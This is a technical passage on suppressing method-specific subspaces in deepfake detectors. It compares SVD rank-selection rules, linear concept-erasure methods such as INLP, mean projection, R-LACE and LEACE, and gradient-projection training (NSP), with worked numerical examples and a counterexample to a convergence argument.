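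Researchers have used several rules to choose how many directions to keep from such a curve. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the weights of an ordinary image classifier and keeps enough directions to cover about 90% of the sum of the singular values, without squaring them. It treats an image as unfamiliar if little of its feature vector lies in the subspace, and does not remove anything. *SEIS* (2026), a method for comparing representations, applies SVD to feature vectors and keeps 99% of the variance, which corresponds to the squared singular values. Shao and colleagues keep directions until the next singular value is smaller than the largest by more than a chosen factor. *DePass* (2025), a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal components, keeps every direction with a non-zero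 singular value.

These rules can give very different results. The table shows their results for an invented probe for nine programs, with singular values of 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 after centring.

| Rule | Used by | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value more than 4 times the next one | Shao and colleagues (the factor of 4 is invented) | 3 |
| 90% of the sum of singular values | Wang, Lu and colleagues | 6 |
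| 99% of the sum of squares | *SEIS* | 7 |
| All non-zero singular values | *DePass* | 8 |

Three directions would cover 90% of the sum of squares, compared with six for 90% of the plain sum. Saying that a few directions hold "most of the energy" is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of energy.

The cut is safest where the singular values drop sharply. If the third and fourth values are 2.00 and 1.98, a slightly different sample of fakes could swap or mix their directions, and a subspace with $r = 3$ would change considerably. The invented probe's singular values drop from 2 to 1 after the third direction, so $r = 3$ would be fairly stable.

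None of these rules takes the detector's own task into account. Wang and colleagues chose $r$ for S³ by trying several values and measuring how well the detector recognised fakes of other types. For NSP, which weakens gradients during training, two or three directions worked best, and they recommend $r = 3$. They argue that one direction leaves too much of the method-specific signal and that four or more may remove cues that transfer. For NAE, which turns down neurons in a trained network, they use $r = 1$ for every network. The two choices needn't conflict, because NAE uses the direction to select neurons and doesn't project it out of the features.

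Wang and colleagues chose $r$ by training a detector on face swaps and comparing different values on entirely synthetic faces, which they also used to test the finished method. In practice, a developer has no fakes from new programs to tune on. A fairer procedure would leave out one training program at a time, build the detector and the subspace from the others, and choose the $r$ that works best on the programs left out.

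### A test on vision transformers

Zhou and colleagues studied how many directions a probe needs, in the work with the random-subspace control mentioned earlier. Their probes estimated the distance from the camera to each part of an indoor scene, rather than detecting forgeries. They used frozen features from DINOv2, iBOT and MAE, three image networks trained without labels. The main probe took features from four layers at once, a total of 4,096 numbers for each small patch of the image, and sorted distances into up to 256 bins.

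After training a probe, they applied SVD to its weights, projected the features onto the first $k$ directions, and fed the projected features to the same probe without retraining it. For comparison, they used a random $k$-dimensional subspace and the residual left after subtracting the projection from the features. They measured the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

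With all directions, the share was 0.916 for DINOv2, 0.820 for iBOT and 0.603 for MAE. MAE needed 32 directions to reach more than 98% of its full result, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Zhou and colleagues suggest that MAE needs fewer because a linear probe can recover only coarse distances from its features, but finer detail from DINOv2's. The share was below 0.18 for both the random subspaces and the residuals.

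The number of directions needed also depends on the layer. When the researchers probed single layers of DINOv2, eight directions did almost as well as the full set up to layer 11, but fell behind from about layer 12 on. With 64 or 128 directions, the results stayed close to the full probe's in nearly every layer of all three networks. An S³ probe uses the final features, so a small rank that works in an early layer would be a poor guide to the rank it needs.

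The experiment shows that the leading singular vectors can reproduce most of a probe's performance. The failure of the two comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. A random subspace with 32 of 4,096 dimensions keeps less than 1% of a vector's squared length on average, so a fixed probe could hardly have worked with it. The residual has a similar problem, because removing the first $k$ directions from the features is equivalent, for a fixed probe, to deleting the largest terms from its weights. The residual might still contain information about distance that a new probe could learn to use. Training a new probe on the residual would test this.

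The second test matters more for S³ than the first, because S³ aims to weaken information about the method, not preserve it. In the three-program example, a probe restricted to axis 2 keeps 75% of its energy and can still recognise program 1. Yet removing axis 2 leaves enough information to separate programs 2 and 3 perfectly if their traces are clear. A probe can thus predict well from far fewer directions than a developer must remove to prevent good predictions.

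Zhou and colleagues also used the decomposition to compare layers. They split each singular vector into four parts, one per layer, and calculated each layer's energy by adding up the squared lengths of its parts, weighted by the squared singular values. In DINOv2, layers 12 and 18 together accounted for 72.5% of the energy and the final layer for 10.3%. These percentages are the layers' shares of the total squared probe weights, so the scaling problem applies here too. A layer whose features have small values would need larger weights and so appear more important, unless the features were first put on a common scale.

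### SVD of other weight matrices

Two related techniques also apply SVD to a network's weights, but they decompose different matrices, and their leading directions have a different meaning.

Effort, the detector based on CLIP, decomposes the weights that CLIP already had before anyone trained it on deepfakes. Du, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?*, give the formula. If $M$ is one of CLIP's weight matrices, with singular vectors $U$ and $V$, Effort leaves the first $k$ terms of its SVD unchanged and restricts the update to the remaining directions:

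$$\Delta M = U_{k+1:}\, \hat\Sigma\, V_{k+1:}^\top,$$

where training adjusts only $\hat\Sigma$. The idea is that the leading terms hold CLIP's general knowledge of what images depict, while the others have room for forgery traces. Effort therefore protects its leading directions, and S³ suppresses its own. Effort also uses no method labels, so nothing in the decomposition separates the traces of one program from cues that all programs share. Du and colleagues consider the strict division too rigid and propose a small, low-rank update that may also change the leading directions.

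In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, applied singular value decomposition to the difference, and added only the terms with the largest singular values back to the original weights. They tested this on three models and four text classification tasks. In one task, recognising toxic comments, mentions of certain social groups often accompany the label "toxic" and so offer a shortcut. They measured shortcut use by the gap in accuracy between examples on which the shortcut works and examples on which it fails. In all 12 combinations of model and task, they could reduce this gap by 23% to 68% while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy.

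Sun and Troitskii remove the smallest terms to reduce shortcuts, while Wang and colleagues suppress the largest in S³. Both choices can make sense because the matrices contain different information. A fine-tuning update contains everything the model learned for its task, and useful patterns may well dominate it. The probe in S³ learns only to tell forgery programs apart, so a large singular value in $W$ indicates a strong contrast between programs, regardless of how important that contrast is to the detector.

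Sun and Troitskii claim that removing terms in order, starting with the smallest singular values, reduces the model's use of the shortcut before it reduces accuracy. In support of this, keeping the smallest terms instead lowered accuracy faster than it closed the gap. They don't claim that shortcuts have small singular values as such. The singular values of the updates looked much the same for every task and declined slowly, with about three quarters of the terms needed for 90% of the energy. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may also come from moving the model back towards its original, less biased state.

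They also built a case in which this order should disappear. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, so that the marker alone predicted the label perfectly. The fine-tuned model scored only 51% on a test set in which the marker was uninformative. Removing more and more of the update raised accuracy to 87%, but only by almost restoring the original model, which had scored 88%. A deepfake detector trained on a few programs may be closer to this case than to the toxic comments, because recognising those programs also solves its training task completely. If so, the size of the terms in its fine-tuning update would be a poor guide to which of them are shortcuts.

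## Projecting the subspace out of the features

The most direct way to suppress the method-sensitive subspace $S$ is to leave the feature extractor unchanged and subtract each feature vector's component in $S$ before the vector reaches the head. Most of the theory comes from work on text, but the proofs hold for any feature vectors.

### The basic operation

If the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ directions that span $S$, the new feature vector is

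$$z' = z - \alpha\, U_r U_r^\top z.$$

Complete removal ($\alpha = 1$) sets every reading along the $r$ directions to zero, which may be an unusual value. If the readings along some direction average 6 and an image has a reading of 7, moving it to 0 may put it far from anything in the training data. The centred version measures from the average feature vector $\mu$:

$$z' = z - \alpha\, U_r U_r^\top (z - \mu).$$

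This moves the reading from 7 to 6. The versions with and without centring differ by the same vector for every image, so with a given head, all scores differ by the same constant. The AUC is therefore identical, but a fixed cut-off between "real" and "fake" may stop working without centring.

The developer can then keep the old head or fit a new one. With the old head, the uncentred version gives a score of

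$$h \cdot z' + b = (h - \alpha\, U_r U_r^\top h) \cdot z + b,$$

so suppressing part of the features has the same effect as suppressing the same part of the head's weights. For example, if $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$, $S$ is the second axis and $\alpha = 0.5$, the head in effect becomes $(1, -1, 0.5)$.

A new head can undo partial suppression. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves a reading, but the new head can restore its influence by doubling the corresponding weight, and without regularisation there is no penalty for doing so. With a penalty on squared weights, restoring the reading's influence multiplies the penalty on that weight by $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 4 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the reading completely, so that no weight can restore it, and the guarantees below all concern this case.

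### What complete removal can guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a removal method of the same name (short for "least-squares concept erasure"), proves that linear classifiers cannot predict a label from feature vectors if and only if all classes have the same mean feature vector. The feature vectors then linearly guard the label, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions. The cross-entropy loss that trains the probe is convex.

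Suppose first that the fakes from every program have the same mean, $\mu$. A linear predictor's average prediction for one program's fakes is then its prediction for $\mu$, which is the same for every program. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each program's fakes is at least the loss of that average prediction. Always guessing the prediction for $\mu$ would therefore do at least as well as using the predictor.

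Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. That guess assigns each program a probability equal to its share of the fakes, $\pi_k$. If no small change in the weights lowers the loss, the gradient for every column of the probe must be zero. In the probe's update rule, the step for program $k$ starting from the constant guess is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(y_k - \pi_k)\, z] = \pi_k \mu_k - \pi_k \mu = \pi_k(\mu_k - \mu),$$

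which is zero only if $\mu_k = \mu$. The right-hand side is also the program's column of the cross-covariance, so equal means and zero cross-covariance are the same condition.

For a deepfake detector, this means that any linear head gives the same average score to the fakes from each program in the training data. That average could be close to the scores of real images or far from them, and fakes from programs absent from the training data could have a different average.

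Let $C$ be the cross-covariance and $P$ the matrix that projects each $z$. Projection changes the cross-covariance to $PC$, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when $PC = 0$, meaning that it removes every direction in the span of $C$'s columns. Spectral attribute removal, which decomposes the cross-covariance, does this if it removes all the directions with non-zero singular values. With nine programs, there are usually eight such directions.

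The subspace in S³ will generally not meet this condition. It has too few directions, because Wang and colleagues recommend a rank of at most three. Adding more directions may not be enough, because the inverse covariance in the probe's weights can tilt their span away from the span of $C$.

S³ doesn't aim for complete removal, but Wang and colleagues did project the subspace out of the features for one illustration, using Xception and entirely synthetic faces. In a two-dimensional plot, the images no longer clustered by program, while real and fake images stayed apart. This is encouraging, but the programs might still be separable in the dimensions the plot leaves out. Training a new probe on the projected features would test this better.

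### An example with two programs

The earlier lighting example shows how much the choice of direction can matter. Within each program, both features had variance 1 and their correlation was 0.8. The programs' means differed by $(1, 0)$, and the probe pointed along $(1, -0.8)$. Suppose also that the feature vectors follow normal distributions and that both programs produced equally many fakes.

Along that direction the means are 1 apart and the variance is $1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36$, so the standard deviation is 0.6. A cut-off halfway between the means is 0.83 standard deviations from each, so the probe is right about 80% of the time.

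Removing the probe's direction leaves only the direction perpendicular to it, $(0.8, 1)$ scaled to length 1. Along this direction, the means are still 0.62 apart and the standard deviation is 1.33. The old probe is now useless, but a new one with its cut-off halfway between the means, 0.23 standard deviations from each, can reach 59% accuracy, which is better than chance.

Removing the mean difference $(1, 0)$ instead leaves only the second feature, which has the same distribution for both programs. Accuracy falls to 50%.

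### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, deals with the leftover information over several rounds. Each round trains a new probe on what is left of the features and projects out its directions. The rounds stop when a new probe can do no better than always guessing the most common label. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. In the example above, the second round removes $(0.8, 1)$, which leaves nothing of either feature, although removing a single direction would have been enough.

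*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which INLP removed gender from text features but also considerably reduced accuracy on profession, which it was meant to preserve. The features were vectors that the language model BERT had computed from short biographies, compressed to 300 dimensions. A linear classifier recovered gender with 99.3% accuracy before removal and 99.0% after one round of INLP. After 100 rounds, gender accuracy was 53.2%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender, and profession accuracy had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%.

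Removing too many dimensions can also mislead researchers about what a network uses. *LEACE* repeats an earlier experiment that removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had the largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed only 17 and had the largest effect at layer 11. A developer who used INLP to find which layers of a detector rely on method traces could be misled in the same way.

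### Mean projection

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which projects out the difference between the class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. On word vectors, one projection prevented linear prediction of gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. With $K$ programs, mean projection needs $K - 1$ projections, which together remove the span of the cross-covariance.

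The paper attributes INLP's inefficiency to the classifier it typically uses, a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. If the classes are separable, only the points nearest the gap determine the classifier's direction. Most of the points in each class may be distributed quite differently, so the class means can still be far apart after that direction is projected out.

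INLP's one apparent advantage over mean projection came from removing many dimensions and had little to do with gender. The similarities between word vectors matched human judgements better after INLP (a correlation of 0.489) than after mean projection (0.373), but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to mean projection.

Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose that along some direction, 90% of program A's fakes have a reading of 1 and the rest −9, while all of program B's fakes have a reading of 0. Both means are 0, so mean projection would not remove this direction. Yet with equal numbers of fakes from each program, a cut-off at 0.5 identifies the program correctly 95% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Erasing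 the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the means are equal. In this example the AUC is 0.9.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the means with Tukey medians, which are central points that outliers can't move far. It guarantees that any linear classifier will afterwards misclassify at least a certain number of points, but that number is very low in high dimensions. For programs with 1,000 fakes each and feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, it is only one fake. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in so many dimensions, and the researchers recommend ordinary mean projection in practice.

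### R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues instead search for the projection that leaves the best possible linear predictor as weak as possible. They write this as a game between the predictor's weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell(y_n,\ \theta \cdot P z_n).$$

The weights minimise the loss $\ell$, and the projection maximises it. For linear regression with a single target, the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the features and the target. INLP would first remove the direction of that covariance multiplied by the inverse covariance of the features, for the same reason that the probe in the two-program example pointed along $(1, -0.8)$ and missed part of the difference.

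There is no such formula for classification. R-LACE, the practical version, relaxes the problem by allowing $P$ to remove only a fraction of each direction, then alternates small improvements to $\theta$ and $P$. On the BERT biographies, removing one direction found by R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to 52.5%, while profession accuracy was still 78.9%.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. For each of six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards, removing one direction reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the more common answer. Removal makes an attribute uninformative by making it the same in every picture, which can mean adding it to pictures that lacked it. Removing the direction for glasses put something resembling sunglasses on every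 face, and removing the one for smiles blurred the area around the mouth.

### LEACE

Mean projection and full spectral attribute removal are orthogonal projections, so they subtract exactly what lies along the unwanted directions. LEACE achieves linear guardedness with a smaller change to the features. Let $\Sigma_z$ be the covariance of all the feature vectors, regardless of program. The formula is

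$$z' = z - \Sigma_z^{1/2}\, Q\, \Sigma_z^{-1/2} (z - \mu),$$

where $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $\Sigma_z^{-1/2} C$. Reading from right to left, LEACE centres the vector and whitens it, which gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations. It then isolates the part that covaries with the label, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it. If some direction has no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

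With two programs, the formula simplifies to

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot (z - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\, \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the means and $w = \Sigma_z^{-1}\delta$ points in the same direction as the ideal probe's weights. LEACE thus uses the probe's direction to decide how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $w$ is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. If the overall mean is zero, then

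$$(z_1, z_2) \mapsto (z_1 - (z_1 - 0.8 z_2),\ z_2) = (0.8 z_2,\ z_2).$$

Mean projection sets the first feature to zero. LEACE replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second feature. This keeps the information about lighting and removes that about the program. The table compares all the methods on this example, and its last column gives the average squared distance between the old and new feature vectors.

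| Removal | Gap between means | Best linear accuracy | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| Probe direction, or one round of INLP | 0.62 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Two rounds of INLP | 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Mean projection | 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0 | 50% | 0.61 |

*LEACE* proves that no other linear map, with or without an added constant, achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change. This remains true when the distance measure weights some directions more than others.

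LEACE is an oblique projection, so it doesn't move points at right angles to the subspace where they end up. Unlike an orthogonal projection, it can make vectors longer. Applying it to every layer of a language model in turn made the vectors in some layers grow without limit. Mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection fixed this, and the mixture preserves linear guardedness because both matrices map the cross-covariance to zero. Such growth is less of a concern for a detector that applies the projection once, just before the head.

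### Keeping the old head or fitting a new one

The directions that a projection maps to zero form its kernel, and its outputs form its range. In the example, mean projection and LEACE both have the line along $(1, 0)$ as their kernel, but the range of mean projection is the second axis and the range of LEACE is the line along $(0.8, 1)$.

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that the range makes no difference if the developer fits a new head without regularisation. Two projections with the same kernel then lead to identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. The reason is that a head with weights $\theta$ on the projected features computes

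$$\theta \cdot (Pz) = (P^\top \theta) \cdot z.$$

As $\theta$ varies, $P^\top\theta$ ranges over exactly the vectors orthogonal to the kernel. Fitting a head to the projected features is therefore the same as fitting one to the original features with its weights constrained to be orthogonal to the kernel. In the example, any new head depends only on the second feature, whichever projection was applied first.

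The range matters if the developer keeps the old head. For example, the head $h = (1, 0.5)$ gives the features $z = (2, 1)$ a score of 2.5. The score falls to 0.5 after mean projection and to 1.3 after LEACE. The range also matters when a new head is trained with a penalty on its weights, because the penalty depends on $\theta$ and not only on the predictions. SPLICE, the method Holsteg and colleagues propose, chooses the range to protect information about the main task.

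*LEACE* describes a large-scale test on frozen language models, in which the researchers removed part-of-speech information from every layer using either LEACE or full spectral attribute removal. The error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. LEACE raised the error less than spectral removal did in all seven models, so it is a good method to try first for a developer who wants to keep a detector's old head.

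Refitting the classifier can bring back some of the bias that the projection removed. On the BERT biographies, applying LEACE reduced profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The paper also measured how much the share of correctly classified people in each profession differed between men and women, and this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This can happen even though gender is linearly guarded, because guardedness applies to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that a classifier may still be able to recover gender within a subset such as nurses.

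Ravfogel and colleagues nonetheless recommend fitting a new head, since the old one may perform poorly on projected features. The choice is harder for deepfake detection. A new head trained on the same programs can learn to use any method traces that the projection missed, because those traces still help classify the training data. The old head avoids this risk because it is not retrained, but it may have relied heavily on what the projection removed. Testing both heads on programs left out of training would show which problem is worse.

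### Nonlinear traces

A nonlinear classifier can still recover the label when the means are equal. Suppose half of program A's fakes have a value of 2 along some direction and half have −2, while all of program B's fakes have 0. Both programs have a mean of 0, but the squared value is 4 for every fake from A and 0 for every fake from B.

Such traces are common in practice. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The corresponding figure was 81.6% after mean projection, according to Haghighatkhah and colleagues, and above 90% after R-LACE. The results depend on the classifier and the settings. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel did no better than chance after INLP, whereas *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky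 and Belinkov, 2023) reports 94.4% for the same type of classifier. One failed attempt to recover the information is therefore poor evidence that it is gone.

This matters less if the projection comes just before a linear head, which can't square a reading. The scores of different programs may still have different spreads, as in the example with readings of 2 and −2, and a program with a wide spread will have more fakes on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the projection comes earlier, the nonlinear layers after it may recover the method, so Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues advise feeding the output of linear removal only to linear classifiers.

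Several researchers have tried to remove nonlinear traces as well. Iskander and colleagues train a neural network $f$ as the probe, with $f(z) = 0$ where it is undecided, and move each vector towards that boundary:

$$z' = z - \frac{f(z)}{|\nabla f(z)|^2}\, \nabla f(z).$$

They then train a new probe and repeat. For a linear probe without a constant term, this is ordinary projection. On the gendered word vectors, their method reduced the nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, a clear improvement but still well above chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) used another approach that brought some classifiers close to chance, and the label became harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions.

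Such methods probably have limits. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a trade-off between hiding the label and keeping the features useful. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the features could contain the label in encrypted form.

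### Artefacts in projected data

The projection guarantees equal means only for the fakes that the developer used to compute it. In a new sample the means will differ slightly, so a probe may again do a little better than chance. Testing on the original sample avoids this difference but is uninformative because, as He and colleagues note, LEACE guarantees that an optimally fitted probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data it was fitted to.

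Cross-validation on the same data can even give results below chance. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) applied INLP to product reviews labelled positive or negative, then trained classifiers on most of the projected reviews and tested them on the rest. If the projection had only removed the information, accuracy should have been about 50%. With representations based on word counts, it fell to zero almost immediately. With BERT vectors it also fell well below 50%, though this took more rounds, especially for larger datasets.

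Johansson proves why this happens for mean projection combined with a classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearest mean. After projection, both classes have the same mean $c$. If we leave out one point $z_i$ from a class with $n$ points, the mean of the remaining points in that class becomes

$$c - \frac{z_i - c}{n - 1}.$$

When both classes have the same mean $c$, leaving out a point $z_i$ moves the mean of its own class away from it. The point is then closer to the mean of the other class, so the classifier gets it wrong, unless the point lies exactly at $c$. For example, if one class has readings of 1 and −1 and the other has readings of 2 and −2, both means are 0. Leaving out the 1 moves the first mean to −1, and the 1 is then closer to the second mean.

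The projection thus adds information about the labels to the arrangement of the points. Johansson found that a point's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label, most strongly when there were many more features than points. He then used an algorithm that groups dissimilar points together, and it often recovered the original labels perfectly. This worked even on random data that had contained no information about the labels before the projection.

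The developer can avoid these artefacts by fitting the projection on one set of fakes and testing it on another, preferably from different source videos.

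## Suppressing the subspace during training

Projecting the features just before the head does not change the feature extractor, so the network cannot learn new cues to replace the ones it loses. Null Space Projection (NSP) instead weakens the part of the training signal that lies in $S$ while the extractor is training, to push the extractor toward other cues.

### The gradient rule

The training signal is the gradient $g$, a list of $d$ numbers that gives the change in the detection loss for a small change in each entry of $z$. Training passes $g$ backwards through the extractor to work out how to adjust its parameters. NSP first replaces it with

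$$g_{\text{new}} = g - \alpha P g, \qquad P = U_r U_r^\top.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing in $S$ reaches the extractor. With $\alpha = 0.7$, 30% of it does.

For a linear head with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient has a simple form:

$$g = (p - y)\,h,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of "fake" and $y$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image. Every image therefore pushes its features along the same line, the direction of the head's weights, and only the size and sign of the push differ. In the first example of a head, with $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$, the score was 0.5 and $p$ was 0.62. If the image is a fake, then $g = -0.38\,h = (-0.38, 0.76, -0.19)$. If $S$ is the second axis and $\alpha = 0.7$, NSP changes this to $(-0.38, 0.23, -0.19)$. The extractor receives the signal it would get from a head with weights $(1, -0.6, 0.5)$, although the score still comes from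 the full head.

This formula covers only the detection loss. Wang and colleagues also mention reconstruction and contrastive losses in their notes on data sampling but do not define them. The gradients of those losses could point in other directions.

### The schedule

Training has three stages.

1. For the first three epochs (passes through the training data), only the detector learns. The probe is frozen and NSP is off. Wang and colleagues let the extractor use method-specific signals at this point because they help training to converge.
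2. Updates then alternate. One trains the detector with the probe frozen, and the next trains the probe with the detector frozen. The probe therefore follows the features without influencing them.
3. Once the alternation is stable, NSP starts. The suppression strength $\alpha$ rises in a straight line from 0 to its target over five epochs, so that an inaccurate early subspace does little damage.

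The probe has to keep training because the extractor keeps changing, and a direction that identified a program in one epoch may not do so a few epochs later. The schedule in the paper's text recomputes $U_r$ after every epoch of probe training, but the pseudocode recomputes it in every iteration. For Xception, the extra computation adds 30 seconds to a 72-second epoch.

Recomputing the subspace also lets NSP track method information that moves to a new direction, but NSP can suppress only $r$ directions at a time. With nine programs, a centred probe can use eight directions, so with $r = 3$ NSP leaves the gradient along the other five unchanged.

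### Suppressing gradients is not suppressing features

According to the abstract of the S³ preprint, the training-time method softly suppresses the subspace "in feature representations", but the equations suppress gradients, which is a weaker intervention. Suppose that during the warm-up the extractor has learned to give fakes from program A a reading of 2 along some direction in $S$. Setting $g_{\text{new}}$ to zero along that direction stops the detection loss from directly changing the reading, but does not reduce it.

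NSP weakens gradients whether they raise or lower an image's reading along the shortcut direction. If a real image happens to resemble program A's fakes, the ordinary gradient would correct the mistake by lowering that reading. NSP weakens this correction as much as it weakens the learning of the shortcut.

The head can also keep using the shortcut. The rule does not change the gradient for the head's weights, $(p - y)\,z$, so the head will increase its weight on any component of $z$ in $S$ that helps classify the training images. A penalty on the head's sensitivity to directions in $S$ would address this more directly.

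A shortcut that the head already uses can slow the learning of other cues. Suppose a fake has a score of 4, of which 3.5 comes from $S$. Then $p$ is 0.98, the error $p - y$ is only −0.02, and the image contributes almost no gradient, inside $S$ or outside it. If the developer had projected $S$ out of the features before computing the score, the score would be 0.5 and the error −0.38, about 21 times as large, so the image would still help train the extractor to find other evidence.

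The Adam optimiser also weakens partial suppression in S³, because it divides each gradient by its recent size. If a parameter affects only readings inside $S$, NSP with $\alpha = 0.7$ shrinks its gradient to 30% of its original size at every step, and Adam's division restores the parameter's update to almost its full size. Most parameters affect readings both inside and outside $S$, so Adam would usually undo only part of the suppression.

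Wang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the features of a detector trained with NSP on entirely synthetic faces. The clusters for the different programs were less distinct than without NSP, but the programs remained partly separable, which is consistent with a partial effect.

### Does the loss still fall?

Removing part of the gradient might stop the detector from learning its main task. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, using a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over a very small step. If the features move by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the loss changes by about

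$$-\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{new}} = -\eta \left( |g|^2 - \alpha\, |U_r^\top g|^2 \right).$$

They correctly conclude that the bracket cannot be negative, but their reason, that both of its terms are non-negative, is insufficient because the second term is subtracted. Projecting a vector onto a subspace never makes it longer, so $|U_r^\top g|^2$ is at most $|g|^2$, and the bracket is at least $(1-\alpha)|g|^2$. For any $\alpha$ up to 1, a small enough step of this kind therefore does not raise the loss.

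The trouble is that training cannot move the features freely. It changes the extractor's parameters, and the features move as a result. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the parameters. A step of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta J^\top g_{\text{new}}$, so the features change by about $-\eta JJ^\top g_{\text{new}}$ and the loss by about

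$$-\eta\, g^\top J J^\top g_{\text{new}}.$$

Without NSP, $g_{\text{new}}$ equals $g$ and this quantity is $-\eta\,|J^\top g|^2$, which is never positive, but with NSP it can be positive. This objection and the following counterexample are new analysis, not taken from the S³ preprint.

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls two features, with $z_1 = 2\theta$ and $z_2 = -\theta$. Then

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

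Let $g = (1, 1)$, so that lowering either feature lowers the loss, and let $S$ be the first axis. Lowering $\theta$ reduces $z_1$ by twice as much as it raises $z_2$, so ordinary training lowers $\theta$, and the loss falls. Complete suppression replaces the gradient with $(0, 1)$. The extractor receives only the signal to reduce $z_2$, so it raises $\theta$. This raises $z_1$ by twice as much as it reduces $z_2$, so the loss rises. The table gives the changes for several values of $\alpha$, in units of $\eta$.

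| $\alpha$ | Change in $z_1$ (suppressed) | Change in $z_2$ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the features move exactly as far along the forbidden axis as they would without NSP, but in the opposite direction. The rule therefore guarantees neither that the loss falls nor that the features' components in $S$ stay constant.

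The example shows that NSP lacks a guarantee, but NSP may still work in practice. A real extractor has millions of parameters and can usually adjust its features more independently than this one. The head's update also lowers the loss, which may outweigh any increase from the extractor's update. The guarantee holds if $JJ^\top$ keeps $S$ and its complement separate, so that a push outside $S$ never moves the features inside it.

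A developer could test this during training by computing the gradient for the extractor's parameters with and without NSP and taking the dot product of the two. A negative result means a small step of plain gradient descent on the extractor would raise the loss. *Suppressing Gradient Conflict for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) addresses a related problem. Its detector learns from both original and synthesised forgeries, whose gradients can conflict, so the method searches near the total gradient for an update that lowers both losses as much as possible.

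### What stable accuracy can prove

Wang and colleagues also report that performance on the type of forgery used in training hardly changes for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and they take this as confirmation that the suppressed directions are shortcuts and not transferable cues. But the experiment they cite trains on face swaps and tests on entirely synthetic faces, so it measures transfer to another type. Their main results, which do not vary $\alpha$, do include tests on the training type, where NSP changed Xception's AUC by less than 0.003.

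Even a perfectly stable AUC would not support the conclusion. Shortcuts are useful on the training programs by definition, so removing one that the detector relies on should reduce accuracy there unless other cues can replace it. If other cues can replace a shortcut, they could equally well replace a transferable cue. Suppose each fake in the training set contains both blending marks and a trace of the program that made it, and either is enough to recognise it. Removing either one would leave the AUC unchanged, so we could not tell from the AUC which had been removed. The AUC would also stay the same if NSP had removed very little, which is a real possibility for a method that leaves existing features in place.

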